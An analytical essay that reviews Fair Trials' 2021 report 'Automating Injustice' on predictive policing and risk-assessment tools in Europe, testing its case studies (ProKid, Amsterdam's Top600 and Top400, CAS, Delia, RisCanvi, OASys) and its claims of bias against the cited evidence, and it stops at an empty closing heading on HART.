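# Fair Trials' "Automating Injustice" (2021): a report on predictive policing and risk assessment in Europe

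## What is the report, and how was it made?

Fair Trials' *Automating Injustice* is a report on the software and scoring methods that European police, prosecutors, prisons and probation services use to try to predict crime or rate the risk a person poses. Fair Trials is an international non-governmental organisation that campaigns for fair criminal justice. It does its own research, supports court cases and presses for changes in the law. Its contacts for the report are Griff Ferris, a legal and policy officer; Bruno Min, the legal director for the UK and international work; and Misha Nayak-Oliver, an assistant legal and policy officer.

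Fair Trials released *Automating Injustice* on 9 September 2021, according to Computer Weekly's *NGO Fair Trials calls on EU to ban predictive policing systems* (2021). Five months earlier, the European Commission had proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, in a draft that would have left predictive policing legal as a "high risk" use. The European Parliament was due to debate the use of AI by police and courts in early October. At the launch, Fair Trials called on the EU to ban predictive policing systems outright. The report is therefore both research and lobbying, which affects which facts it includes but is no reason to disbelieve them.

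The longest part, about nineteen pages, describes thirteen systems, grouped by the stage of criminal justice at which officials use them. "Automating Injustice" then makes three general objections, arguing that the systems discriminate, undermine the presumption of innocence (the right to be treated as innocent until proven guilty according to law), and are hard to scrutinize. Shorter passages cover human oversight and children. The recommendations fill a single page, followed by more than 300 footnotes.

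### The terms

There is no agreed definition of AI, and several of the thirteen systems would barely qualify. Fair Trials therefore also writes about automated decision-making (ADM) systems, a broader term for any system that processes data into outputs that make or influence decisions. It argues that simple and advanced systems raise overlapping problems and do similar harm. Someone whom the police visit because of a score is no better off if the score came from a points table. A law that covered only machine learning would also miss systems that use points tables. However, some criticisms fit only some of the systems. The criticism that nobody can trace how a system reached its output, for example, may apply to a neural network but not to a points table, which anyone can add up.

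Cassandra is a very simple risk assessment system that Ukraine's Ministry of Justice announced in September 2020 for use in pre-trial and pre-sentence reports. A probation officer enters answers to set questions, the program assigns points to each answer, and the total, from 0 to 97, represents the likelihood of a new offence. The minister said that Cassandra would later assess the risk factors automatically and use other state data about the offender, but Fair Trials found no public information on how it would do so.

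Many of the tools rely on actuarial risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an outcome from facts that were associated with it in past cases. An analyst searches the records of people whose later history is known for facts that were more common among those who reoffended, such as a young age at first conviction. The analyst then weights each fact by the strength of that link. For a new person, the tool combines the weights of the facts that apply. The result is the rate at which people with similar records reoffended, and it can't identify which of them will.

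Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their behaviour. Predictive policing uses data to forecast who may offend (person-based) or where and when crime may occur (place-based). Germany has both kinds. Its Federal Criminal Police Office launched RADAR-iTE, a person-based system, in 2017. Case workers enter what the police know about the behaviour of people already on file as militant Salafists, and fixed rules rate each person's risk of committing a violent act as high, conspicuous or moderate. A case handler then decides what to do.

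SKALA, a place-based system in North Rhine-Westphalia, ranks neighbourhoods of about 400 households each week by their likelihood of burglary, and each police district receives the top 1.5 percent. The state's criminal police office (LKA NRW) built it on decision trees, which split areas according to past offences and purchased data on residents, buildings, incomes and transport links. According to the office's own final report, *Abschlussbericht Projekt SKALA* (2018), SKALA used no personal data. A map of this kind can affect who meets a patrol, though it does not profile anyone by itself.

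### The thirteen systems

The table follows Fair Trials' own account of who uses each system, for what, and since when.

| System | Country | User | Purpose | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProKid | Netherlands | Dutch police | Risk assessment of children and young people | 2011 |
| Top600 | Netherlands | Amsterdam municipality, police, social services | Risk modelling and profiling | 2012 |
| Top400 | Netherlands | Amsterdam municipality, police, social services | Risk modelling | 2015 |
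| National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS) | UK (England) | West Midlands Police, Home Office, other forces | Risk assessment and profiling | 2016 |
| Sensing Project | Netherlands | Roermond police | Risk assessment and profiling | 2018 |
| RADAR-iTE | Germany | Federal Criminal Police Office | Individual risk assessment | 2017 |
| Crime Anticipation System (CAS) | Netherlands | Dutch police | Geographic crime prediction | 2017 |
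| Delia (formerly KeyCrime) | Italy | Police in Milan | Geographic and individual crime prediction | 2008 |
| SKALA | Germany | North Rhine-Westphalia criminal police office | Geographic crime prediction | 2015 |
| Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) | UK (England) | Durham police | Prediction of reoffending, for prosecution decisions | 2017 |
| Offender Assessment System (OASys) and Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS) | UK (England and Wales) | Prison and Probation Service | Prediction of reoffending | 2013 |
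| Cassandra | Ukraine | Ministry of Justice | Risk assessment | 2020 |
| RisCanvi | Spain | Catalan Department of Justice | Risk assessment of prisoners | 2009 |

Fair Trials dates the Sensing Project to 2018 in the heading and to 2019 in the text. OASys dates back to 2002, and its electronic version reached the whole prison and probation service in 2013.

All six countries except the United Kingdom and Ukraine belong to the EU. Five of the thirteen systems are Dutch and three are British. The thirteen do not include VioGén, the Spanish police's tool for assessing the risk of repeated partner violence, which is often discussed alongside them.

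### How Fair Trials chose and researched them

"Automating Injustice" describes its method in one sentence, in a footnote. Fair Trials lists open-source research, freedom of information requests, published literature, and interviews with affected people, lawyers, practitioners and experts. The case studies rely mostly on published work by others. The section on the Sensing Project draws on an Amnesty International investigation, and the most striking finding about HART came from the British campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Public Interest Litigation Project, a Dutch organisation, made the information requests about the Top400. Much of the testimony about the Top600 comes from Dutch newspapers and an ethnographer's fieldwork. Fair Trials also did some interviews itself, including with lawyers who had seen OASys reports, but it doesn't name the lawyers or give numbers, so readers cannot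 judge how many of them had the same experience.

None of this makes the case studies unreliable. The criteria for the two Amsterdam lists come from official web pages, and a municipality is a very good source on its own policy. But the case studies vary greatly in depth. The report spends more than two pages on the Top600's criteria, penalties and personal accounts, but only a few paragraphs on RADAR-iTE, drawn almost entirely from a police press release.

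Fair Trials writes that its list of systems is not exhaustive. It chose systems that represent the most common types, and systems that show the breadth of discrimination and the "most harmful impact" on individuals and their rights. A selection like this can establish that a practice exists. For example, one documented system would be enough to prove that Dutch police score children partly on whether they have been victims or witnesses. The selection can also show how harm comes about, from the data put into a system to the police visit to someone's home.

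"Automating Injustice" cannot show how common the harm is. Fair Trials picked some of the systems because they were harmful, so the finding that they are harmful can't be generalized to the systems it left out. A tool that police tried and dropped, or one that led to fewer people in custody, was less likely to be included. The thirteen cases also can't show what share of European forces use such tools, or whether Amsterdam is typical of Dutch cities, let alone Italian ones.

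Nobody can draw a representative sample of these systems where police do not disclose which ones they use, and Fair Trials criticizes that secrecy. Part of its argument also doesn't need a representative sample. If it is wrong in principle to act against people because of a statistical model's predictions, it is wrong however many forces do it. The argument is weaker where it generalizes from the cases to all such systems, for example in claiming that their data will "almost inevitably" rely on law enforcement records. The sample cannot support claims like that, so they need an argument about how the systems work.

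### Checking a footnote

In a passage on German burglary software, Fair Trials writes that an independent study found that Precobs, a commercial program that Bavarian police used, had no significant influence on crime rates. The footnote cites a 2014 evaluation that Hunt and colleagues wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They studied an experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, where the police were not using Precobs.

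The missing study was done in Baden-Württemberg, not in neighbouring Bavaria. The Max Planck Institute for criminal law in Freiburg independently evaluated Precobs there twice, as Gerstner and Dohse (2023) recount in *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*. In Bavaria, the state police ran their own feasibility test from October 2014, according to the Bavarian government (Bayerische Staatsregierung), and the interior minister was pleased enough with it to announce a permanent purchase of Precobs or something similar.

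Precobs is based on the observation that one burglary often leads to another nearby. When a new burglary fits the pattern, the program raises an alert, and police step up patrols within 500 metres of the scene, usually for seven days. The first evaluation covered the winter of 2015–16 in the Stuttgart and Karlsruhe police areas and had no randomised control group. Gerstner (2019), in *Predictive Policing*, concluded that the software could predict higher risk to a certain extent and that its preventive effects were moderate. The state's data protection commissioner, in the LfDI Baden-Württemberg press release *Big Data bei der Polizei* (2017), read the same study as showing hardly any positive effects. Fair Trials could therefore have supported a claim close to the one it printed if it had cited the right country. "No clear effect" would have been safer than "no significant influence", because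 a study of that design could not settle whether the software had an effect.

The second evaluation is better evidence, but it came out too late for Fair Trials to use. In the winter of 2017–18, the researchers randomly decided whether each alert that an operator had accepted would be sent to the local police or withheld. Gerstner and Dohse report that, in the raw comparison, 82 percent of the automatic alerts that were sent had no follow-up burglary, against 67 percent of those withheld. For alerts that operators had created themselves, the order was reversed, with 73 percent for those sent and 84 percent for those withheld. Neither difference was statistically significant.

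They found an effect only after adjusting for police presence, the distance to the nearest main-road junction and the distance to the program's high-risk zones. With those adjustments, they estimated that each alert sent out prevented about 0.29 follow-up burglaries, or roughly one for every three or four alerts. They could not rule out that the burglars had gone to the next town instead. In Stuttgart, an average alert took about 79 hours of police work, so if the estimate holds there, preventing one burglary took about 270 hours.

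One odd-looking footnote is not enough to estimate the error rate among the other three hundred, but it is a reason to check a note's source before repeating the claim.

SKALA raises a different problem because the finding is real but easy to misread. Fair Trials quotes a 2018 police evaluation as finding "no robust statistical results that indicate an effect". LKA NRW's *Kooperative Evaluation des Projekts „SKALA“* (2018) explains that the evaluators, a police unit working with an outside institute from Bremen, had little hope of reliable figures because of earlier studies. They still tried an experiment. For four weeks they added low-risk neighbourhoods to the forecasts without telling the police, then compared arrests and burglaries. Gerstner and Dohse report that the numbers were too small to yield anything useful.

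SKALA's forecasts did better than chance. LKA NRW reports that burglary was often three to four times more likely in the selected neighbourhoods than elsewhere. The evaluation did not establish whether sending patrols there prevented any burglaries. Polizei NRW's *Further strengthening of data analysis to combat residential burglary in NRW* nevertheless announced that every district police authority would receive the forecasts from the start of 2021.

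## How do the Dutch, Italian and Catalan systems work, and what did the report find?

### ProKid

The police in Gelderland-Midden, a Dutch region, developed ProKid to identify at-risk children from records that officers already kept. The program searches for children who have had contact with the police as suspects, victims or witnesses, and for incidents at their home addresses. It also uses their age, gender and past offences, and the police history of parents and others in the home. It then applies fixed rules to assign each child one of four colours: red for critical danger, orange for a problem child or problem address, yellow for a developing risk, and white for no sign of risk. A child's rating can rise if a sibling or friend has a high rating.

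Fair Trials treats several versions of ProKid as one. The police used the original, ProKid 12-, to refer children under 12 to youth care. A later version covers 12-to-18-year-olds. Its developers worked from police records of 31,769 children (20,141 boys and 11,628 girls) who had been suspects, victims or witnesses in 2007. In *De predictieve validiteit van het vroegsignaleringsinstrument ProKid Plus*, Delsing and Scholte (2016) say that a tool of this later kind estimates the risk that a young person will commit a violent or property offence. Fair Trials correctly objects that it estimates the chance that the police will register the child in connection with a crime, since a child who steals and never gets caught looks the same in the data as one who never stole.

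Fair Trials writes that over a third of children assessed by the under-12 version of ProKid had their risk levels "mis-assigned". Its source is *Pilots ProKid Signaleringsinstrument 12- geëvalueerd* (Abraham, Buysse and colleagues, 2011), an evaluation for the Dutch justice ministry of pilots in four police regions. Between 1 September and 1 December 2010, ProKid rated 2,444 children red, orange or yellow. The evaluators counted 1,542 of those reports as justified, leaving 902, or 37 percent. The real share was probably higher, because the 1,542 include 295 reports that nobody had yet checked. Without them, staff had rejected 902 of 2,149 reports, or 42 percent.

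However, the figure does not measure false positives (people scored as high risk who do not go on to do what was predicted), because nobody followed the children to see which of them later offended. Staff rejected reports because an address was unreliable, an officer had entered the wrong type of incident or the wrong role for the child, or the incident was old or irrelevant. In one region the same report could come up white one time and orange the next. Amsterdam accounted for 357 of the roughly 510 system and registration errors. A police employee checked the coloured reports before passing any to youth care, so many of the mistakes should not have reached youth care.

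The colours also depended on where a child lived. The rules called for a search of the past 12 years of police records, but one region could go back only seven years and another only five. A shorter search finds fewer incidents at an address, which tends to lower the rating.

Fair Trials leaves out the evaluation's main argument in ProKid's favour. Police referred 681 of the children to youth care. From a sample of 191, Abraham and colleagues estimated that between 115 and 202 of them needed help and were not yet known to the care services. They concluded that ProKid supplemented ordinary police referrals, even though it did not work properly in any of the four regions. They had planned to compare these regions with four that did not use ProKid, but a change of police computer system ruined the comparison, so the study can't show how many of these children officers would have found without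 ProKid.

Families do not always welcome being identified as at risk. Fair Trials quotes a family who lived in fear of losing their child after a wrong assessment of neglect and domestic violence. It also describes a father whose criminal record should have been erased after five years. ProKid linked the record to his child's profile, which revived it and raised the child's rating.

### The Top600

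Amsterdam's Top600 lists people whom the police have repeatedly arrested for "high-impact crimes" such as robbery, burglary and serious assault. It began in 2011 according to the city's own account, *Aanpak Top600 en Top400* (openresearch.amsterdam), though Fair Trials gives the year as 2012. More than forty organisations took part, combining care with enforcement (van Grinsven and Verwest, *Vijf jaar Aanpak Top600*, 2017).

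The Public Prosecution Service said its approach was to "punish quickly, severely and consistently", which meant asking for higher sentences, actively prosecuting minor offences and confiscating valuables. Police closely watched people on the list and called out to them by name in the street. Eline Groenendaal, a lawyer, wrote that Top600 staff had phoned her client's new employer to ask whether he knew who he was dealing with, and that her client lost the job.

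Fair Trials reproduces a translation of the entry criteria from the city's website. One criterion is that in the past five years "you have been presented to a bankruptcy judge". Fair Trials later calls this a "clear example" of linking crime to socio-economic factors, and argues that the Top600 directly targets people with money problems.

The translation is almost certainly wrong. The Dutch term is *rechter-commissaris*, a title shared by the judge who supervises a bankruptcy and the examining magistrate in a criminal case. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Bestrijding georganiseerde criminaliteit* (2023), a letter from the justice minister to parliament, gives the criteria in Dutch. To be listed under the route it describes, a person must meet all of these conditions:

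- at least three arrests as a suspect in a high-impact crime in the past five years;
- at least one such arrest in the past two years;
- at least one occasion in the past five years when the police brought the person before a prosecutor, over a high-impact crime, to go on to the *rechter-commissaris*.

A judge who sees someone over a robbery is an examining magistrate. The minister's letter came two years after Fair Trials' report, and its criteria differ somewhat from the ones Fair Trials reproduces, which also require criminal sentences. But both versions list this condition with arrests and prosecutions, where a bankruptcy would make no sense.

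That removes the report's best evidence that the Top600 selected people for being poor. The remaining evidence is the city's statement that many people on its lists had unpaid fines. The minister also lists debts, homelessness, addiction, psychiatric illness and mild intellectual disability among their problems. Many of them were probably poor, but none of the published criteria selected them for that reason.

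The Top600 is a policy based on past conduct, and it makes no forecast whose accuracy anyone could check. The published criteria contain no weights, score or probability, and a person either meets them or doesn't. The city did expect people with long records to offend again, or the list would have had little point. Fair Trials calls the Top600 an "automated risk modelling and profiling system", and PILP's *Top400* (2022), a study by the Dutch litigation group that made the information requests, calls it a "predictive identification programme".

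Fair Trials quotes a Dutch police page on person-based policing in general, which says that police also rank people by their score on the RTI, a risk assessment instrument that predicts a person's risk of violence. But this score does not seem to have decided who was on Amsterdam's list. Gemeente Amstelveen's *Ontwikkeling Top600* (2025), a letter from the government of a neighbouring town that took part in the scheme, states that people could be added only if they met "hard" police and conviction criteria. The Dutch police stopped using the RTI in 2023.

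Fair Trials' better complaint is that arrests counted towards staying on the list even when nothing came of them. This complaint doesn't depend on prediction. Groenendaal described a client, "Jesse", who had no conviction for street robbery. Because he was on the list, police arrested him whenever they were looking for a street robber, and each arrest helped keep him there, even though they usually found after a day that he was not the robber.

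This is a defence lawyer's account of her own client, but the minister's criteria show how it could happen. One appearance before the magistrate counted for five years, during which new arrests could satisfy the other two conditions even if they led to no charge. A 24-year-old from the Diamantbuurt neighbourhood described the same problem. Police arrested him three times for street robberies in 2011 and 2012 and released him each time before a judge had assessed the arrest, but he stayed on the list.

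In January 2020 the list held 469 people. That May, the Dutch public broadcaster NPO reported that more than a third of the "Top 600 boys" were of Moroccan descent. The criteria select people by their arrests and prosecutions, so this figure mainly reflects whom Amsterdam's police and courts deal with for these crimes. The figure alone is not enough to separate differences in offending from differences in policing.

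### The Top400

The Top400, which started in 2015, is much closer to a prediction. It targeted young people who the city feared would slide into crime. Fair Trials writes that it covered children under 16, but openresearch.amsterdam describes the group as young people and young adults.

There were two ways onto the list. The first was for people whom the police had suspected of a high-impact crime at least once in the past five years and who had at least three "care" points. Youth probation counted as two points. People also got points for placement under supervision, frequent absence from school, three or more changes of primary school, an arrest between the ages of 12 and 14, and involvement in a domestic violence incident as a victim, witness or suspect. A boy would therefore qualify without any conviction if the police had suspected him of burglary once in those five years, he often missed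 school, he had changed primary school three times and he had seen his father hit his mother.

The second way onto the list required only one arrest in the past five years, plus concern about contact that the young person or people around them had had with the police. The city told these young people that "figures show" they have a good chance of ending up in crime. In July 2016, 125 people were on the list because of ProKid.

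Fair Trials writes that the Top400 also targets victims and witnesses. By the published criteria, nobody could be listed for that alone, because both routes onto the list required a suspicion or an arrest. But having been a victim could decide whether someone was listed, which is troubling because a child who had suffered violence at home was more likely to be put on a crime-prevention list than one with the same police record who had not.

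The criteria also have a weak basis. PILP's information requests suggest that the city asked its districts and neighbouring municipalities for their ten most "troublesome" young people, removed those already on the Top600, and looked for what the rest had in common. This method cannot find risk factors. If most of the nominated children had missed a lot of school, that might be because truants become offenders, or because officials find truants troublesome. To tell the difference, the city would have needed to follow a group of children over time, including some nobody had nominated.

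Young people stayed on the Top400 for at least two years. One mother said that if parents refused the care it offered, officials would report them and threaten to take their children away.

### The end of the two lists

The Top600 ran for its first twelve years without a study of its effects. Beijersbergen, Tollenaar and colleagues (2023) then examined reoffending for the WODC, the justice ministry's research centre, in *The effectiveness of the Top600 programme*. They matched people on the list with a control group and used difference-in-differences regressions to compare how each group's offending changed over time (appendices to the full study, WODC, 2023). They found no indication that the programme reduced reoffending.

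This does not prove that the programme had no effect. Police watched people on the Top600 closely, which uncovers more crime, so those people's records could have looked worse even if their behaviour improved. The researchers ran extra analyses on this "enforcement paradox". Gemeente Amsterdam (2023), the city's reply to the study, called the main result disappointing but pointed out that the study had not looked at subgroups, so the programme might still work for some people, such as those who could be motivated to change. The study also did not test the programme's other two aims, to improve people's prospects and to keep their younger relatives out of crime. It is still much better evidence than openresearch.amsterdam's statement that the approach had "much effect".

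The study led Amsterdam to end both lists in their old form. In February 2025 the city announced a new approach and a new name for 2026 (NL Times, *Amsterdam changes approach against Top600 repeat offenders*, 2025). According to Gemeente Amstelveen, the new approach also replaces Veilig Alternatief ("Safe Alternative"), the Top400's later name, and the old lists were to take no new entries in the second half of 2025. The municipality adds that police, city districts, prisons and care providers can now nominate people, and that the partners decide together whether each one needs a case manager. They weigh offences against the person's circumstances and regularly review whether the person should stay. Amsterdam has since abolished the Top600.

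Some of the changes answer Fair Trials' complaints. The programme no longer aims to keep younger siblings out of crime, because that aim had stigmatised families. There are also plans for parents and people who have been through the programme to advise on it, and for a committee to examine how it protects their rights. But the new approach is harder to dispute because it relies on judgements about a person's circumstances, whereas someone on the Top600 could count their arrests and show that the list was wrong.

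Staff also had some discretion under the old system. The analyst, the person compiling the file and the case manager could each reverse a selection, according to the entry for both lists in the Dutch government's algorithm register (Overheid.nl). The same entry rates the selection method as low risk and names wrongful inclusion as one of the main risks. The accounts of people on the list make it difficult to agree that wrongful inclusion was a small matter.

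### The Crime Anticipation System

Dutch police have used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) across the country since 2017. It divides the map into small squares and estimates how likely crime is in each, so that police can decide where to patrol.

Fair Trials relies here on a 2018 paper by Serena Oosterloo and Gerwin van Schie, who traced CAS's inputs to three sources. The police crime database supplies past crimes and the addresses of known offenders. CAS uses these to calculate the distance to the nearest known offender and the number of recently active offenders within 500 and 1,000 metres. The national statistics office supplies averages for age, income, benefits, house prices and family size. Municipal records supply the street locations.

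CAS originally also counted an area's "non-Western" residents who had at least one foreign-born parent. The category was offensive, and it was also odd, since it treated people of Japanese and Indonesian origin as Western, along with every European nationality except Turkish. The police dropped this indicator in 2017.

Fair Trials argues that the remaining data can stand in for ethnicity, and that using benefits data reflects a belief that poor people commit more crime, since CAS doesn't also count millionaires. The comparison is good, although CAS uses house prices and incomes, which would distinguish rich areas as well as poor ones. More importantly, all of this evidence concerns CAS's inputs. Fair Trials writes that the outputs are "likely" to reproduce bias, but gives no figures on which neighbourhoods CAS selected, how often crime followed, or what officers did when they got there.

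### Delia

Delia, formerly KeyCrime, is designed to identify past crimes that the same person or gang committed. Police in Milan first used it in 2008. They enter the time and place of each crime and whatever victims and witnesses remember, such as height, build, accent, clothing, weapons and vehicle. The software adds police reports and camera footage, then compares crimes to find ones similar enough to form a series. It uses the intervals, targets and locations in a series to forecast when and where the next crime will happen and what the offender will look like. Its maker, also called KeyCrime, claims that Delia uses 1.5 million variables.

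One of them is ethnicity, which the developer called "essential" to an investigation. Fair Trials lists this beside RisCanvi's use of nationality as an example of discrimination. But RisCanvi uses nationality to help rate the risk of a known person, whereas Delia uses ethnicity to help describe an unknown robber, as a police artist would. This can still do harm, because a patrol told to expect a young North African man at a certain corner may stop several who have done nothing. The man described may not even exist if the software has linked the wrong crimes.

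Fair Trials also criticizes the developer for refusing to publish accuracy figures, which he called "unimportant". KeyCrime's claims about court use were inconsistent. The company advertised that Delia's documentation helps prosecutors convict people of several crimes instead of only the last one, but the developer said the software had "no scientific value in court".

Fair Trials does not discuss a study by the economist Giovanni Mastrobuoni of robberies in Milan, where two police forces took turns patrolling the same parts of the city and only one had the software. This came close to a random experiment, and the force with the software solved a larger share of robberies. The result suggests that linking crimes can help to catch serial robbers. It does not show how many innocent people police stopped or whether ethnicity affected the forecasts. The company later went into liquidation.

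### RisCanvi

The Catalan prison service has used RisCanvi since 2009 to assess every prisoner on arrival and every six months afterwards. The system rates four risks: violent reoffending, self-harm, violence inside the prison, and breaking the conditions of release.

Assessment starts with a short screening, which uses ten risk factors to rate the prisoner as high or low risk. If the result is high, or if an official asks for it, staff do a full assessment with 43 factors. Several professionals interview the prisoner over several days and enter their findings, and the program rates the person as low, medium or high risk. A committee then accepts the rating or overrides it with written reasons. Prisoners rated low can get day release or conditional release. If a high-risk prisoner is about to leave, the prison informs the police and judicial authorities.

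Some factors concern the prisoner's criminal and prison record, such as age at the time of the offence, escape attempts and disciplinary reports. Many others concern education, mental health, family, friends and problems with drugs or alcohol. The most questionable include a parent's criminal history, "sexual promiscuity" and membership of a "socially vulnerable" group. The calculation also uses age, gender and whether the prisoner is Spanish or foreign. Fair Trials is right that nationality is an explicit input, which is rare among the thirteen systems. But the report gives no error rates for Spanish and foreign prisoners, so readers cannot tell how much nationality changes a prisoner's rating, or in which direction.

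The committee's power to override the rating is meant as a safeguard, but it also makes the rating harder to challenge. A Spanish law professor explained to Fair Trials' readers that because the rating is not binding, the law treats the decision as the prison's own. A prisoner who appeals must therefore challenge the committee's decision, even if the committee simply followed the program. Fair Trials does not know how often committees do this, so it cannot settle whether the safeguard is real.

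To show the danger of further automation, Fair Trials cites a study of SAVRY, another tool used in Spain. Professionals use it to assess violence risk in young offenders, and the study compared it with machine-learning models. The models predicted reoffending more accurately, but among people who did not reoffend, they rated foreigners as high risk almost twice as often as Spanish nationals. This is a serious finding about machine learning, which RisCanvi does not use. The Catalan prison authorities considered adding it around 2016 and decided that it would not improve the results enough to justify the cost.

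## Does the evidence show that the systems are biased and opaque?

Fair Trials did no testing of its own, and most of its case studies contain no figures on who received a wrong rating. Its claim that the systems discriminate therefore rests mainly on an argument about police data, which has four steps:

1. Police records show what the police have done, such as whom they stopped and arrested. They don't show all crime.
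2. Police stop and arrest some ethnic minorities disproportionately often.
3. A model trained on these records learns to predict what the police will do next.
4. Police act on the predictions, which creates new records that seem to confirm them.

### How well the argument holds

The claim about records is truer of some crimes than of others. Police usually hear of a burglary from the victim, but they find most drug possession by searching people. Where officers patrol therefore affects a burglary map such as SKALA's less than it would affect a map of drug crime. Lists of people depend more on police decisions, because even when a victim reports a burglary, the police decide whom to arrest for it.

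There is good evidence that policing falls more heavily on some ethnic groups than others. In the West Midlands in 2019–20, police were four and a half times as likely to stop and search a Black person as a white person, and only 14 percent of all stops led to an arrest. *New Technology, Old Injustice* (Ferris and Lyall, 2025), a report for the civil liberties group Statewatch, cites a finding by France's human rights ombudsman that young men perceived as Black or Arab were 20 times as likely to be stopped by police as the rest of the population. Stop rates alone don't show whether the cause is prejudice or differences in who is out on the street, but officers' own accounts are harder to attribute to such differences. In a 2012 study for the Amsterdam police, one officer described stopping more Moroccans in one district and more Antilleans in another.

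HART, the Durham police's tool for predicting reoffending, shows how a model can end up predicting what police do. The study that checked its accuracy counted a new arrest as a new offence. It examined three people whom HART would have rated low risk but who had then apparently committed a serious offence. Police took no further action against two of them, and a court acquitted the third.

The Sensing Project in Roermond, a Dutch town, shows how acting on a prediction creates records. Cameras read number plates, and a program gave each car points for fitting the police's profile of travelling pickpockets and shoplifters. If officers checked a high-scoring car and found nothing suspicious, the car was still entered in the police system, and that entry raised its score the next time it came to Roermond.

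### A feedback loop in numbers

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with simple mathematics. For example, two districts, North and South, might have the same amount of crime, but police have 60 past records from North and 40 from South because they used to patrol North more. Each morning one officer picks a district at random, with the odds set by the records, so North starts with a 60 percent chance. The officer is equally likely to find a crime in either place, and each crime found becomes a new record.

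On average, 60 of the next 100 records will come from North. After 1,000 new records, North will have about 660 and South about 440. North's lead will have grown from 20 records to 220, although the districts are equally safe, and the officer will still go to North 60 percent of the time. The data can't correct the mistake because nobody records the crimes in the district where the officer isn't.

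Ensign and colleagues show that North's long-run share also depends on chance. It is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting records, here Beta(60, 40). In about 19 runs out of 20, it would settle between 50 and 70 percent. When crime rates are equal, then, the loop tends to preserve the old inequality without making it worse.

The runaway effect appears when crime rates differ even slightly. If an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11 percent chance in the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second.

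Crimes reported by victims change this greatly, because people report them whether or not an officer is nearby. If these reports count as much as the crimes the officer finds, about 53 of the next 100 records in the example with equal crime would come from North, instead of 60. When the officer spends a share *x* of days in North, North's share of new records is (1 + *x*)/3. This equals *x* only when *x* is one half, so the patrols drift towards an even split.

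Including crimes reported by residents also limits runaway feedback. If two districts have crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, and reported crimes count as much as those police discover, the equations of Ensign and colleagues give the second district 53.6 percent of patrols, close to its 52.4 percent share of crime. However, this assumes that people report crime equally in both places. If South's residents reported half as many crimes as North's, perhaps because they distrusted the police, North would end up with two-thirds of the patrols even with equal crime.

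Ensign and colleagues also propose a repair. If officers spend 90 percent of their time in a district, the police should discard 90 percent of the incidents they discover there when updating the model. In simulations with data from Oakland, California, this brought the forecasts close to the true rates. This counts against Fair Trials' suggestion that such bias may be too ingrained to remove. But the repair depends on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go, so it would not help if they chose whom to search by skin colour. It also applies only to forecasts of where crime will happen, not to lists of people.

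Clean data may not prevent a biased feedback loop either. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues generated artificial crime histories in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* and found that the choice of model can create such a loop by itself. This work shows that a loop is possible and which conditions make it worse, but none of it measured what happened in a European city.

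### Which biases has anyone measured?

A group can be over-represented on a list even if the tool has the same error rates for every group. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 100 of the 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool correctly flags 80 percent of those who reoffend and wrongly flags 10 percent of those who don't. It flags 240 people in the first group (160 correctly and 80 wrongly) and 170 in the second (80 correctly and 90 wrongly). The first group makes up more of the list, although a person who doesn't reoffend has the same one-in-ten chance of being wrongly flagged in either group.

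This is why the large share of men of Moroccan descent on Amsterdam's Top600 can't settle whether the list treated them unfairly. Testing that means comparing error rates across ethnic groups, which requires each person's rating, later record and ethnicity. Fair Trials notes that most European countries forbid the collection of criminal justice data by ethnicity or don't routinely collect it. Dutch police don't record suspects' ethnicity at all. Even a force that wanted to run the test would often lack the data.

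The test has its own weakness, because the later record also comes from the police. If the police watch one group more closely, a wrongly flagged member of that group is more likely to be arrested, which makes the flag look right. The measured error rates could therefore be equal across groups even when the true rates are not.

England and Wales do record ethnicity, and their prison and probation service has published some of the best evidence. Its staff use the Offender Assessment System (OASys) to score people on their education, work, drug use, relationships, attitudes and other factors. Two formulas combine these scores with demographic details and the person's criminal record, one to predict violent reoffending and the other to predict non-violent reoffending. The service found that both worked less well for Black offenders, and that the non-violent formula also worked less well for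 people of mixed ethnicity. By 2015 it had collected almost seven million OASys assessments. When the likely sentence is under two years, an assessment can influence whether someone goes to prison.

"Less well" means the formulas were worse at separating those who would reoffend from those who wouldn't. The errors could have gone in either direction, so this finding doesn't show that Black offenders' scores were too high. Fair Trials also doesn't say how large the difference was.

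A shorter tool, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS), uses a person's age, gender, number of past cautions and convictions, and age at the first one. Age at first caution could plausibly be a proxy for how closely the police watched someone's neighbourhood, but the only evidence Fair Trials presents for this is that the tool uses that input. It doesn't compare error rates.

The 2019 study by Songül Tolan and colleagues, which compared SAVRY with machine-learning models, found that the models' errors disadvantaged foreigners. The models had a higher false-positive rate for foreigners and were less likely to rate them as low risk. This is the strongest evidence in *Automating Injustice* of unequal errors, but it does not concern a tool in use.

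No test is needed to show bias in the Sensing Project, because its designers wrote nationality into the rules. A car scored points for having a Romanian number plate. According to Fair Trials, it could also score points for coming from Germany, carrying several passengers or being a German rental car three to five years old. Police research had found that about 60 percent of suspected pickpockets and shoplifters at the Roermond shopping centre were Dutch and about 22 percent came from Eastern Europe. The police then built the profile around "mobile banditry", which by their definition only foreigners could commit. They also admitted to Amnesty International that they couldn't show whether the project prevented any thefts.

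For the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a set of prediction tools led by West Midlands Police, the evidence of bias is indirect. An early model was designed to identify people who draw others into crime, using, among other inputs, how often police had stopped and searched each person. Given the stop rates in the West Midlands, this probably affected Black people's scores. But the size of the effect depends on how much weight the model gave to stops, and Fair Trials has no figures on whom the model selected.

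More recent reports cover additional countries but add little measurement. Ferris and Lyall summarise research from 2023 and 2024 in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain, and conclude that predictive systems there lead to racial and socio-economic profiling. Their reasoning is largely the same as in 2021, that the systems learn from historical data that reflect discrimination. Griff Ferris also worked on *Automating Injustice*, so the two reports are not independent.

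The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is not a campaign group, heard evidence that AI profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). An official body now takes the concern seriously, but "disproportionately affect" describes who bears the consequences, which can fall more heavily on one group even if error rates are equal.

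### Was HART little better than a guess?

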